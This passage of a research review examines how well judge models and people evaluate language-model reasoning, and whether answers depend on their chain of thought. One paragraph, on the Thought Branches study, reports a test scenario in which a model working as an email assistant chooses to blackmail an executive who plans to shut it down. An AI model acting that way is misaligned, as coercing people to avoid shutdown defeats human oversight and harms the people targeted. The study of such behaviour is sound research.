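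Physicists labeled 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labeled all of them through a debate, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. In 95.6% of cases, the physicists' labels and the debate labels agreed on whether the final answer was right, and in 79.3% they agreed on whether the solution contained an error. When both identified a first false step, they matched only 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance. In the pilot, pairs of human annotators agreed on the exact step in 43% of cases. So even careful readers with the right training often disagree about where an argument first goes wrong.

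In the final labels, 130 solutions had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer despite an error. Eight judge models then read each solution and reported whether it contained an error and, if so, in which step. They first did this without the answer key. In another condition, the prompt included the correct answer, a statement that it was known to be correct, and a warning that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step.

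The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions a judge flags and the share of error-free ones it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. With the trusted answer, the judges' average rose from 0.637 to 0.796. The improvement looks very different when one separates the three groups. The percentages below follow from the averages Yeadon and colleagues report.

| Solutions | Number | Flagged without the answer | Flagged with the answer |
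|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no error | 130 | 34% | 24% |
| Wrong answer | 83 | about 65% | about 95% |
| Right answer despite an error | 24 | about 52% | about 44% |

The answer key helped judges a lot when the final answer was wrong, because a mismatch proves that the solution contains an error. It didn't help with the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error. Judges flagged these 8 points less often with the key, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3, so the decline may not be real. Across all solutions with right answers, balanced accuracy barely changed, from 0.586 to 0.597. Judges had become more willing to accept any solution that matched the key.

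A program that only checked final answers against the answer key would do better than the average judge. It would catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions (78%), those with wrong answers, and never flag an error-free one, for a balanced accuracy of 0.888. It would miss the other 24 flawed solutions, whose answers were correct, because finding their errors requires reading the reasoning.

The judges differed widely. Without the key, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.844 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.795, while four of the other six scored below 0.6. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged nearly everything, including 92% of the error-free solutions. With the key, weak judges flagged wrong answers almost as often as strong ones did. Qwen3-32B, which had been close to chance without the key, flagged 96% of them, compared with 99% for Fable 5.

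Judges were worse at finding the error than at detecting that there was one. They flagged a flawed solution and identified the step with the error 26% of the time without the answer and 38% of the time with it. Knowing the answer also made them more likely to place the error too late in the solution, which would happen if they worked backward from the conclusion. They did best, at 42%, when they first gave a verdict without the answer and could revise it after seeing the answer. But of the solutions they had initially passed, they then flagged 94% of those with wrong answers and only 18% of the flawed ones with right answers.

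*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It gave step checkers the correct answer on PRMBench, a benchmark of step-level errors, and found no consistent improvement. On one measure, GPT-5.4 nano's score fell from 0.77 to 0.72.

### Swapping the answer

The 24 solutions may differ from the 83 in other ways, such as having subtler errors. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with seven of the eight judges in which they kept each solution the same and changed only the answer the judge saw.

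For 82 of the solutions with a wrong answer, the judges received a false key that gave this wrong answer as the known correct one. The share of these solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key and 39 points lower than with no key. The false key therefore led judges to accept errors they would have caught without any key.

In 177 of these cases, a judge without the key had already identified the exact step containing the error. The judges passed only 2 of these solutions when given the true key, but 98 when given the false one.

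The reverse swap used 50 error-free solutions. The researchers took another model's wrong answer to the same question and presented it to the judge as correct. Flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge blamed a step in the middle of the solution, not just the conclusion, even though experts had found no error in that step.

The false key also misled stronger judges. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong-answer solutions without a key and 19% with the false key, while Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 84% to 27%. It is reasonable to give weight to an answer that the prompt calls known to be correct, just as a student who seems to find an error in a textbook proof may reasonably suspect a misreading. But a judge that does this is partly judging the conclusion instead of the reasoning, so a score obtained with the key overstates how well the judge checks arguments. Judges given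 ordinary benchmark keys will sometimes face the same problem by accident, since 16 of the 99 official answers were defective.

The experiment also supports the suspicion about GPT-4o's labels for well-matched confidence. If knowing the answer can lead a judge to mark correct steps as wrong, it could also lead the judge to mark a reasonable argument as overconfident.

Judges without an answer key can still be influenced by a solution's conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues showed the judges one step at a time, so that they had to assess each step before seeing the conclusion. Balanced accuracy fell slightly, to 0.614, and the share of errors the judges located exactly fell from 26% to 20%. Hiding the conclusion may not have caused these declines, because the change also removed later context and forced a separate decision at every step.

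### How often does a right answer come with flawed reasoning?

In this dataset, 154 solutions had a right answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained an error. The researchers examined the 24 and found that most were not cases of a right answer reached for the wrong reasons.

In eight cases, the model made a false claim that was only exploratory or that it corrected before the end. Seven more contained a false statement about something the question didn't ask about. For example, one model described the phase of a transmitted wave wrongly when the question was only about its amplitude. In another seven, a numerical or algebraic error didn't affect the result. One solution contained the same wrong factor twice, and the two errors cancelled.

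Only 2 of the 24 lacked a valid argument for the answer. One question asked in part whether adding a mute to a violin bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model argued that an amplitude goes down and answered "down", which is correct, but the frequency goes down for a different reason. The other asked how many values in a physical spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly assumed that two values were identical, but its count was still right because the actual values, about 11.79 and 11.85, are both below 14.

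The rate of right answers with flawed reasoning therefore depends on what counts as a flaw. It is 16% if one false statement is enough, and about 1% (2 of 154) if the argument for the answer has to fail. If one also counts the seven calculation errors that were harmless only by luck, the 1% rises to about 6%.

The labeling rule also misses some bad arguments, because an incomplete justification doesn't count as an error unless the claim it supports is false. A solution that tests 2,027 for divisibility only up to 13 and then declares it prime would pass, because every statement in it is true. The train trace would fail because of "4 hours 32", even though the model corrected it immediately. A count of false statements is thus a rough measure of unsoundness that can be too high or too low.

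Other studies report much higher rates. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) found flawed reasoning behind 50–69% of the right answers from three small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were school math, science questions and questions that combine several facts. Three judge models scored each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and a trace counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. One wrong step in an otherwise correct trace is enough to fail it only if the trace has fewer than five steps. A ten-step solution with one false statement, typical of the 24 physics solutions, would score 0.9 and pass if the judges accepted the other nine steps.

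Advani's rate is higher partly because the models are much weaker. It also relies entirely on judge models, and in the physics study, judges without a key flagged 34% of the solutions that experts considered free of error. The false-alarm rate should be lower in Advani's study because school math is easier to judge than frontier physics. Advani's judges agreed with each other reasonably well on a sample of 500 steps, but they may have made the same mistakes. Without a comparison to expert labels, one can't tell how many of the traces they flagged are false alarms.

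Checking the trace with a program avoids this problem if the task is formal enough. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained a model on school-style math problems whose traces a program could check step by step. The share of right answers with an invalid trace was 0.5% on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% with 20, and 31.6% with 23. Accuracy fell from about 99% to 58% over the same range, so invalid traces became common as the model approached its limits. A rate measured at one level of difficulty therefore can't be assumed to hold at another.

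| Work | What counts as a flaw | Share of right answers with a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | The argument for the answer fails | 1% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Any false statement | 16% |
| *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* | A program finds the trace invalid | 0.5–32%, rising with difficulty |
| Advani | Average step score below 0.8 | 50–69% |

GRACE is a benchmark of reasoning about supplied documents, in which annotators marked steps that the documents don't support. Pham and colleagues call such steps unfaithful, but they mean unfaithful to the documents, not to what led the model to its answer. They report that 49.5% of traces with at least one such step still reached the right answer. The comparable figure in the physics study is 22% (24 of 107 flawed traces), not 16%, which is the share of right answers that had flawed reasoning. Pham and colleagues chose their test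 traces because judge models disagreed about them, so the 49.5% figure doesn't describe typical traces.

Wang and colleagues had a reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Super, make 64 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems. Their jury found at least one defect, not counting neutral remarks, in 877 of the 1,920 traces (46%). That count includes traces with wrong answers, which are more likely to contain errors, so the rate among right answers is probably lower. The jury's criticisms contained useful information. When the model retried the flagged problems, it got 71.2% right if told only where the defects were and 76.2% if also told what was wrong and how serious it was.

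### Puzzles that a program can check

Most of the difficulties above come from relying on judgment. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) recommends mechanical checks wherever possible, such as verifying arithmetic or replaying a sequence of actions, and treats scores from a judge with a rubric as weaker evidence. Puzzles suit this approach because a simulator can apply each move and report the first illegal one. The best-known attempt to check reasoning this way started a dispute in 2025.

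In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. As the puzzles grew, accuracy held up at first and then fell to zero. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt made little difference to the size at which this happened.

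The researchers also extracted the candidate solutions from the traces and ran them through the simulator. On easy puzzles, a correct solution tended to appear early, and the model then explored wrong ones. On harder puzzles, wrong solutions came first and the correct one later. Beyond a certain puzzle size, no correct solution appeared. The paper's title suggested more broadly that what looks like thinking in these models breaks down when problems get complex enough.

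Alex Lawsen objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short comment that listed Claude Opus as a co-author. The list of moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles with every disc, so for large puzzles it is longer than a model can output. Some models had written that they were stopping for this reason. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves, models could write one for 15 discs. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the simulator had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles.

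The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct and invalidates the results for those sizes, but it doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The objection about output length is right for the largest towers but not for the sizes at which accuracy first collapsed. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens at roughly ten tokens per move, and the models had up to 64,000. Writing a program shows that a model can produce the algorithm, but not that it can carry out a thousand steps without error. The researchers had supplied the algorithm in one of their tests anyway. Lawsen later wrote that the comment had started as a joke and contained errors.

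*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with changes that addressed the objections. The researchers let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that no single output had to be long. The models still began to fail at around eight discs, which take 255 moves. However, they solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs once the researchers removed the impossible ones. The Tower of Hanoi failures were therefore partly real, but most of the apparent collapse on River Crossing came from the impossible puzzles in the test.

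The finding about where correct solutions appear in a trace remains the most credible, because it concerns puzzles that the models could solve and that fit easily within the limits. It also agrees with the evidence from truncation about models that continue after reaching the right answer. But it concerns models from early 2025, and the simulator checked only the lists of moves, so it would pass a correct list even if the explanation next to it was mistaken.

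To check the explanation as well as the solution, a program needs the sentences in a form it can evaluate. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) does this for logic puzzles by converting each trace into a graph that links every claim to the claims it depends on. A program can then verify the claims. Traces with the same accuracy and length had quite different structures. The method works only where the puzzle's rules determine whether a claim is true, and only if the conversion preserves what the trace states.

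## Does seeing the reasoning help people judge an answer?

Most people who see a model's reasoning only want to know whether to accept its answer. Reasoning helps them if it leads them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. If they accept more of both, it has persuaded them without helping them judge. In experiments so far, reasoning has often raised people's trust. People were best at finding mistakes in tasks where the reasoning was short and they could check it themselves.

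### Exam problems that people couldn't solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, whose comparison of traces and summaries was discussed earlier, studied how seeing reasoning affects the judgments of people who can't work out the answer themselves. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from India's JEE Advanced engineering entrance exam and recruited high school graduates, who would know the subjects but rarely be able to solve the problems. Each participant judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

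Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either R1's full trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or that model's arguments both for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
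| Nothing | 60.9% | 46.7% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 76.0% | 44.8% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 47.9% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% |

The paper reports the first and last columns. Half of the answers were right, so overall accuracy is the average of the other two columns, and the middle column can be calculated from the two reported ones. For the full trace, it is 2 × 60.4 − 76.0 = 44.8%.

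By the paper's figures, seeing the trace helped people recognize right answers but didn't help them catch wrong ones. It raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2. People who saw the trace accepted right answers 21 points more often than wrong ones, while the gap was 8 points for people who saw only the answer. With arguments on both sides, the gap was also 21 points. The paper concludes that traces are "persuasive but not informative", but if that were true, the trace should have raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts.

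The paper also reports that only the two-sided explanation helped people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than they did with the answer alone. But the table shows that the summary did both too, though by small margins.

These samples are too small to support firm claims in either direction. Each condition had about 95 judgments of wrong answers. Even if the judgments were independent, the difference between two conditions would have a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. The real margin is probably wider, because each person made four of those judgments and half of the problems were the same for everyone. The two-sided explanation's 8-point advantage over the trace in rejecting wrong answers could therefore be due to chance. So could the trace's 6.6-point gain in overall accuracy, which has a margin of about 10 points.

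The conclusion that the trace is "persuasive" is uncertain too. People accepted 57.3% of all answers without the trace and 64.5% with it, but this increase is also smaller than its margin of error. Only the increase in accepted right answers exceeds its margin of error, and only slightly.

Participants also said whether the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The paper's percentages imply the following counts:

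| Participant's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

When participants rated a trace as helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, including 84% of the wrong ones. This supports the paper's warning better than the overall averages do. But participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

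People found the trace helpful in 56.5% of cases and the argument written afterwards helpful in 83%, even though only the trace came from the process that produced the answer. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants similarly rated R1's traces as less interpretable than summaries, explanations written afterwards, or correct traces generated by an algorithm.

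### Summaries and arguments on both sides

Arguments on both sides led to the same overall accuracy as the trace but had a different effect on which answers people accepted. With the arguments, people accepted 57.3% of answers, the same share as with the answer alone, and were somewhat better at choosing which ones to accept. If accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, this is a better result than the trace produced, assuming it holds up in a larger study.

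The case against an answer doesn't have to identify a real mistake. In the paper's example, R1 evaluates an integral correctly. The case against its answer lists possible slips, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for part of the calculation, but doesn't show that R1 made any of them. A reader might notice that the objections are all hypothetical and trust the answer more. The list might also just make readers more cautious. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

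*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people did a task when they saw a model's answer alone, a summary of its reasoning or a full trace. Summaries raised trust and made the system more pleasant to use, but people performed no better than with the answer alone. Long traces from an open-weight model made people perform worse. In every condition, people greatly overestimated their own performance.

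This doesn't directly contradict the results with exam problems, because doing a task with a model's help is different from judging its answer. A long trace can distract people from the task. Both studies found that summaries, which are what customers of the leading closed models see, give people little or no help.

*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a much more positive result from 20 volunteers. When they saw a model's explanations, their accuracy on 12 questions about evaluating trust rose by 29% and their confidence by 25%. But explanations can raise accuracy just by pointing people to an answer that is usually right. Such a gain is useful, but it doesn't show that people can tell when the model is wrong.

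### Agreeing with the answer

People may read reasoning less critically when they like its conclusion. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* using moral judgments about images, which people have their own opinions about but can't easily verify. Each of 800 participants saw one image with a short description, a model's reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inserting an invented detail.

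Participants flagged an error in 69% of the chains with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with an omission. They also flagged 15.5% of the intact chains. An omission is harder to notice because every remaining sentence can be true. For example, no prime up to 13 divides 2,027, but this doesn't prove that 2,027 is prime without checking larger primes. Some participants may also have considered the missing step too obvious to need stating, in which case they didn't overlook an error.

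Trust in the system correlated strongly (0.82) with agreement with the verdict. People who missed an error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as people who read intact reasoning. The correlation doesn't show that agreement made people careless, since noticing an error could also lead someone to reject the verdict.

The researchers' manipulation of the verdict is more informative. They made half of the verdicts match the label in the benchmark that supplied the scenarios, and the other half contradict it.

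| Reasoning | Flagged, verdict matches label | Flagged, verdict contradicts label |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

A verdict that contradicted the label made people 17 to 27 points more likely to flag an error, whether or not the reasoning contained a planted one. They caught more errors but also raised more false alarms, so they became more suspicious but no better at telling flawed reasoning from sound. Judge models reacted much the same way when researchers gave them a false answer key.

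Tone also affected how often people flagged a chain. They flagged 50% of chains with words such as "might" and 40.5% of those with words such as "definitely". These averages seem to include the intact chains, so part of the difference may be that people raised fewer false alarms on the confidently worded chains.

Whether the reasoning ends in confidence or doubt can affect people's acceptance of an answer more than a factual error does. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people answers to simple factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The answer stayed the same, but the reasoning was either correct or contained a flaw, such as placing Miami in California. People accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. They accepted 96% when the reasoning ended with a statement of confidence and 84%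 when it ended with a statement of doubt. Whether the reasoning appeared immediately, after a delay or at the press of a button made no significant difference.

### When people know something the model doesn't

Trust in a model's reasoning can also lead people to rely less on their own knowledge. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people act as hiring managers. For each of 40 candidates, participants made a decision, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then made a final decision. For the first 20 candidates, they saw the same ratings as the model, for education and experience. For the other 20, they also saw a rating of personality fit, which counted most in the formula that determined the correct decision. The researchers told them that the model didn't have this rating.

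| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the model, same information | Agreement with the model, extra information | Accuracy gain from extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People who saw reasoning deferred to the model more, even when they knew it lacked the most important rating. With 752 participants, this is much firmer evidence of persuasion than the exam study, though the effect is small, at about 4 points. The loss of accuracy is also less clear than the last column suggests. Showing reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and the model had the same information, so the later gain was smaller partly because accuracy started higher.

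Participants saw a streamlined version of Gemini's reasoning, so the results apply more directly to summaries than to raw traces. The brief version affected agreement about as much as the extensive one, which suggests that shortening the text doesn't prevent people from relying on it too much.

### People who can check the work

People are much better at finding faulty steps when the steps are few and simple. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted errors in some of GPT-5's solutions to school math, logic and factual questions. The solutions averaged about four steps, and 50 participants recruited in university classes saw them in six formats. With plain step-by-step text, participants identified the exact faulty step in 95.5% of flawed solutions and raised false alarms on 7.7% of correct ones. By comparison, physicists labeling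 solutions to frontier physics problems often disagreed about which step was the first false one.

The format people liked best, in which the model states a plan and then carries it out, gave worse results. With it, people found 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the correct solutions. When the model split the problem into smaller questions, people found 90.5% of the errors but raised false alarms on 20.8% of the correct solutions. Each format received only about 50 responses, about half of them on correct solutions, so the difference in false alarms between the smaller-questions format and plain text is about three responses.

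Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, found that people detected more errors when the reasoning was presented in a more structured format. Their 125 participants checked solutions to grade-school math problems. They detected errors at a rate of 73.5% with ordinary text, 80.6% when they could go through the text one step at a time with important numbers in color, and 85.6% when they saw the steps as an interactive diagram. With the diagram, they also took 58 seconds per problem instead of 65.

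The two results are compatible. In the study by Lim and colleagues, each format came from a different prompt, so the reasoning itself changed along with the layout. The interactive displays kept the same steps and made them easier to compare with the problem. But the study of interactive displays drew from a pool of 450 flawed solutions and only 50 correct ones, so it is a weak test of whether the displays also lead people to see errors in correct solutions.

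### Experts

Evidence from experts is more indirect. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes clinicians using a tool that showed how heavily it weighted different measurements in its predictions, not a chain of thought. One doctor found the tool's emphasis on sodium and a hormone level useful because it challenged her habits. A nurse suspected that the tool gave too much weight to uric acid. Clinicians quickly lost trust when the logic seemed medically implausible. Unlike the people judging exam problems, they could compare the logic with their own knowledge. Their reactions don't show whether the predictions they distrusted were wrong.

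Reading a trace also takes time that a doctor may not have. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) withheld the model's traces from primary care physicians, largely because they were too long to review before seeing patients. The paper also argues that traces would be unlikely to improve physicians' diagnoses, because how confident the model sounded in them didn't predict whether it was right. But physicians could learn other things from a trace, such as that the model had ignored a symptom, and the study didn't test whether they would notice.

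*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) objects that step-by-step rationales are a model's own report, with no link to evidence a physician can verify. It favors systems that provide traceable external evidence, which would let a physician check a medical claim against its source. But even a source that supports the claim wouldn't show that the claim led the model to its answer.

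## Which parts of the reasoning does the answer depend on?

Researchers test whether an answer depends on part of the reasoning by changing that part and seeing whether the answer changes. They can truncate the trace, resample from a point in it, insert a mistake, or reword a passage. These methods often give different results about which steps matter, largely because they differ in what they let the model do after the change.

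### Truncating, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing

Much of this work goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wasn't a reasoning model, so it was prompted to think step by step, and it wrote about four sentences per question.

The researchers first cut off the reasoning after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. If the model gives the same answer after the first sentence of a four-sentence chain as after all four, the last three sentences made no difference to the answer.

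In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning so that it was wrong, and the original model continued from there. One question said that 30% of a population own a TV and that 24% of those people own at least four, so the share with four or more is 0.30 × 0.24 = 7.2%. The rewritten sentence changed 24% to 20%. The original model then calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. It relied on the altered reasoning even though the question still contained the right number.

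In the third test, another model that couldn't see the question paraphrased the beginning of the reasoning, and the original model continued from there. This would lower accuracy if the exact wording carried useful information that a reader couldn't see. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task, so this model's wording probably carried no such information.

The table shows five of the eight question sets. The last two columns give the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers intervened.

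| Questions | Accuracy, without → with reasoning | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% → 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% → 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 68% → 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% → 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% → 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model's answers depended heavily on its reasoning in algebra and hardly at all in school science. Answers can depend on reasoning even when it barely improves accuracy. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by one point, but the answers depended on it more than those on any other set except AQuA.

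Models also depended less on their reasoning as they got better at answering without it. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues found the same pattern in addition problems, where dependence was lower for larger models and for easier sums.

If an answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, the model would have given the same answer whatever it wrote. The reasoning could still correctly explain why the model gave that answer, but there is much less reason to expect it to.

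### Why inserted mistakes can understate dependence

When a mistake inserted into the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have ignored the sentence containing it, which would be evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning. But the same result would be evidence of careful use of the reasoning if the model read the sentence and corrected the mistake.

Another problem is that the inserted text may be something the model would never have written. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this with a fictional scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant can blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. They inserted doubts, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop into the model's reasoning. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. When the researchers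 instead had the model generate many possible next sentences and picked one with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and some kinds of sentences eliminated the blackmail entirely. Experiments that insert text from other sources may therefore make reasoning look less influential than it is, at least in decisions of this kind.

Some studies corrupt one step of the finished reasoning but leave the rest, including the conclusion, in place. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that models reading a finished chain of thought tend to take the answer from the text that states it, without retracing the steps, so corrupting a step has little effect when the right answer is still there at the end. In the same paper, two small Qwen models were stopped partway through their own reasoning on grade-school math problems. After the first step, they had the right answer to less than 5% of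 the problems they eventually solved. They needed the steps to produce the answer, even though corrupting a step afterwards might not have changed it. Lanham and colleagues mostly avoided the problem of the leftover answer by having the model regenerate everything after the mistake.

### Resampling from each sentence

Truncation has a different weakness in that it can miss the effect of a sentence that sets up later steps. Suppose a model writes "Let me convert this to decimal first", and the conversion would lead it to the right answer. If researchers truncate the trace after that sentence, the model has to answer before it has converted anything, so the sentence appears to have no effect on the answer. Resampling avoids this by letting the model finish its reasoning.

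In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled from every sentence in 20 traces, averaging 144 sentences each, by a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. For each sentence, they had the model finish the trace 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. In the second set, they kept only continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning, because the model might otherwise write the same thing again.

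They measured a sentence's importance by how much the two sets of final answers differed. If p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is the share with it, then

importance = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a)/q(a)),

where the sum runs over all the answers. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is zero if they are identical. Suppose the model answers 19 in 80% of continuations with the sentence but only 30% without it, and otherwise answers 20. The importance is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

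One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first calculates 5 × 4 = 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary, and the zero at the front doesn't count. As the model pursues this approach in sentences 6 to 12, its chance of eventually giving the right answer falls. In sentence 13 it switches to converting the number to decimal, and its chance rises sharply. The conversion gives 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. The model then detects the conflict with its earlier result of 20, rechecks its arithmetic and finds that it had counted a leading zero.

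Truncation does not show the importance of sentence 13 at all. When the researchers forced the model to answer at that point, its accuracy was zero because it hadn't yet done the conversion.

The two methods also give different results for which kinds of sentence matter most. With forced answers, calculations had the largest effect. With resampling, the largest effects came from sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or revised an earlier step. A calculation produces the number needed for the answer, so it has a large effect on forced answers. But once the model has settled on a calculation, it will usually carry it out and get the same result, so resampling attributes most of the effect to the earlier decision.

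Bogdan and colleagues also found that some attention heads, the components that control which earlier text the model draws on, concentrated on sentences in which the model planned, expressed doubt or checked its work. Sentences that received more of this attention tended to have larger effects on later ones, but the correlation was only 0.22.

These results come from one model and ten problems, which the researchers chose because the model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time. They also left out the reasoning after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. The results therefore show which parts of the reasoning matter while the answer is still undecided, but much of an ordinary trace may come after the answer is settled.

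### Value and advantage

The divergence measure can't distinguish a helpful sentence from a harmful one. In the example above, a sentence that lowered the share of right answers from 80% to 30% would score 0.53, nearly the same as one that raised it. Du and colleagues, in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a signed measure from reinforcement learning.

The value of a point in a trace is the chance that the model reaches the trace's final answer if it continues from there. The advantage of a step is the change in value that the step makes:

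advantage of a step = value just after it − value just before it

Researchers can also define value as the chance of reaching the correct answer, which matters when the trace's own answer is wrong. Either way, they estimate value by resampling.

In one long trace on a geometry problem, a small reasoning model stopped twice to check its work. It first suspected an error in the problem setup and, about 85 steps later, an error in the coordinates of point A. A step's value is the share of 50 continuations from that step that reach the final answer. The first check left the value unchanged, so its advantage was zero. The second raised the value from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 42 percentage points, because it uncovered a sign error in the point's coordinates.

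Both remarks look like the same kind of self-checking. A reader might guess that the more specific one is more likely to help, but couldn't tell that it did without knowing the coordinates were wrong.

### Separating real changes from luck

Du and colleagues applied this to 180 problems from six math benchmarks. Three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each answered every problem ten times with thinking off. They still wrote out steps, but far fewer than with thinking on. The smallest model also answered problems from three of the benchmarks with thinking on. The researchers split the responses into steps at blank lines and generated 50 continuations from each step.

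With 50 continuations per step, comparing two neighboring steps can reliably detect only changes of about 28 points or more. The researchers therefore looked for stretches of the trace where the value stayed roughly constant and pooled the continuations within each stretch. A stretch of 25 steps has 1,250 continuations, enough to detect much smaller changes. They called a step consequential if the value jumped there and the jump was at least 95% likely to exceed 10 points.

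To check the method, the researchers split the continuations into two halves. Between 97% and 99% of the consequential steps the method found in one half were also found in the other. A test that compared neighboring steps one pair at a time had only 10–36% agreement.

The method works less well when the value changes gradually. In simulations where the value rose steadily over five steps, the method wrongly attributed the increase to a single step 81% of the time. Such gradual increases appeared in at most 13% of real responses and were most common with thinking on.

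### How rare influential steps are

About 2% of the smallest model's steps were consequential with thinking off, compared with about 0.5% with thinking on. The second figure is lower partly because the traces are longer, so a few important steps are spread among hundreds of others. Responses averaged about 1.3 consequential steps with thinking off and 0.8 with it on, though the two sets of problems weren't the same.

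Consequential steps were more common on hard problems. Nearly every response to an AIME problem had at least one, while many responses to easier problems had none. This would make sense if the model can solve an easy problem by many routes, so that no single step decides the outcome.

In responses with correct answers, expressions of doubt and self-checks were most often consequential when thinking was off. When thinking was on, calculations and expressions of doubt were most often consequential. This partly agrees with Bogdan and colleagues, who also found that doubt and backtracking mattered more than most other sentences. In responses with wrong answers, the step that stated the final answer was most often consequential. The models sometimes seem to have ended with a wrong answer that the earlier steps hadn't made likely.

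Du and colleagues then tested whether judge models could identify the consequential steps by reading the response. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer, the whole response and one step to rate. The judges did better than chance, which would score about 0.02, but the best scored only 0.065. A perfect judge would score about 0.6 because the labels are noisy.

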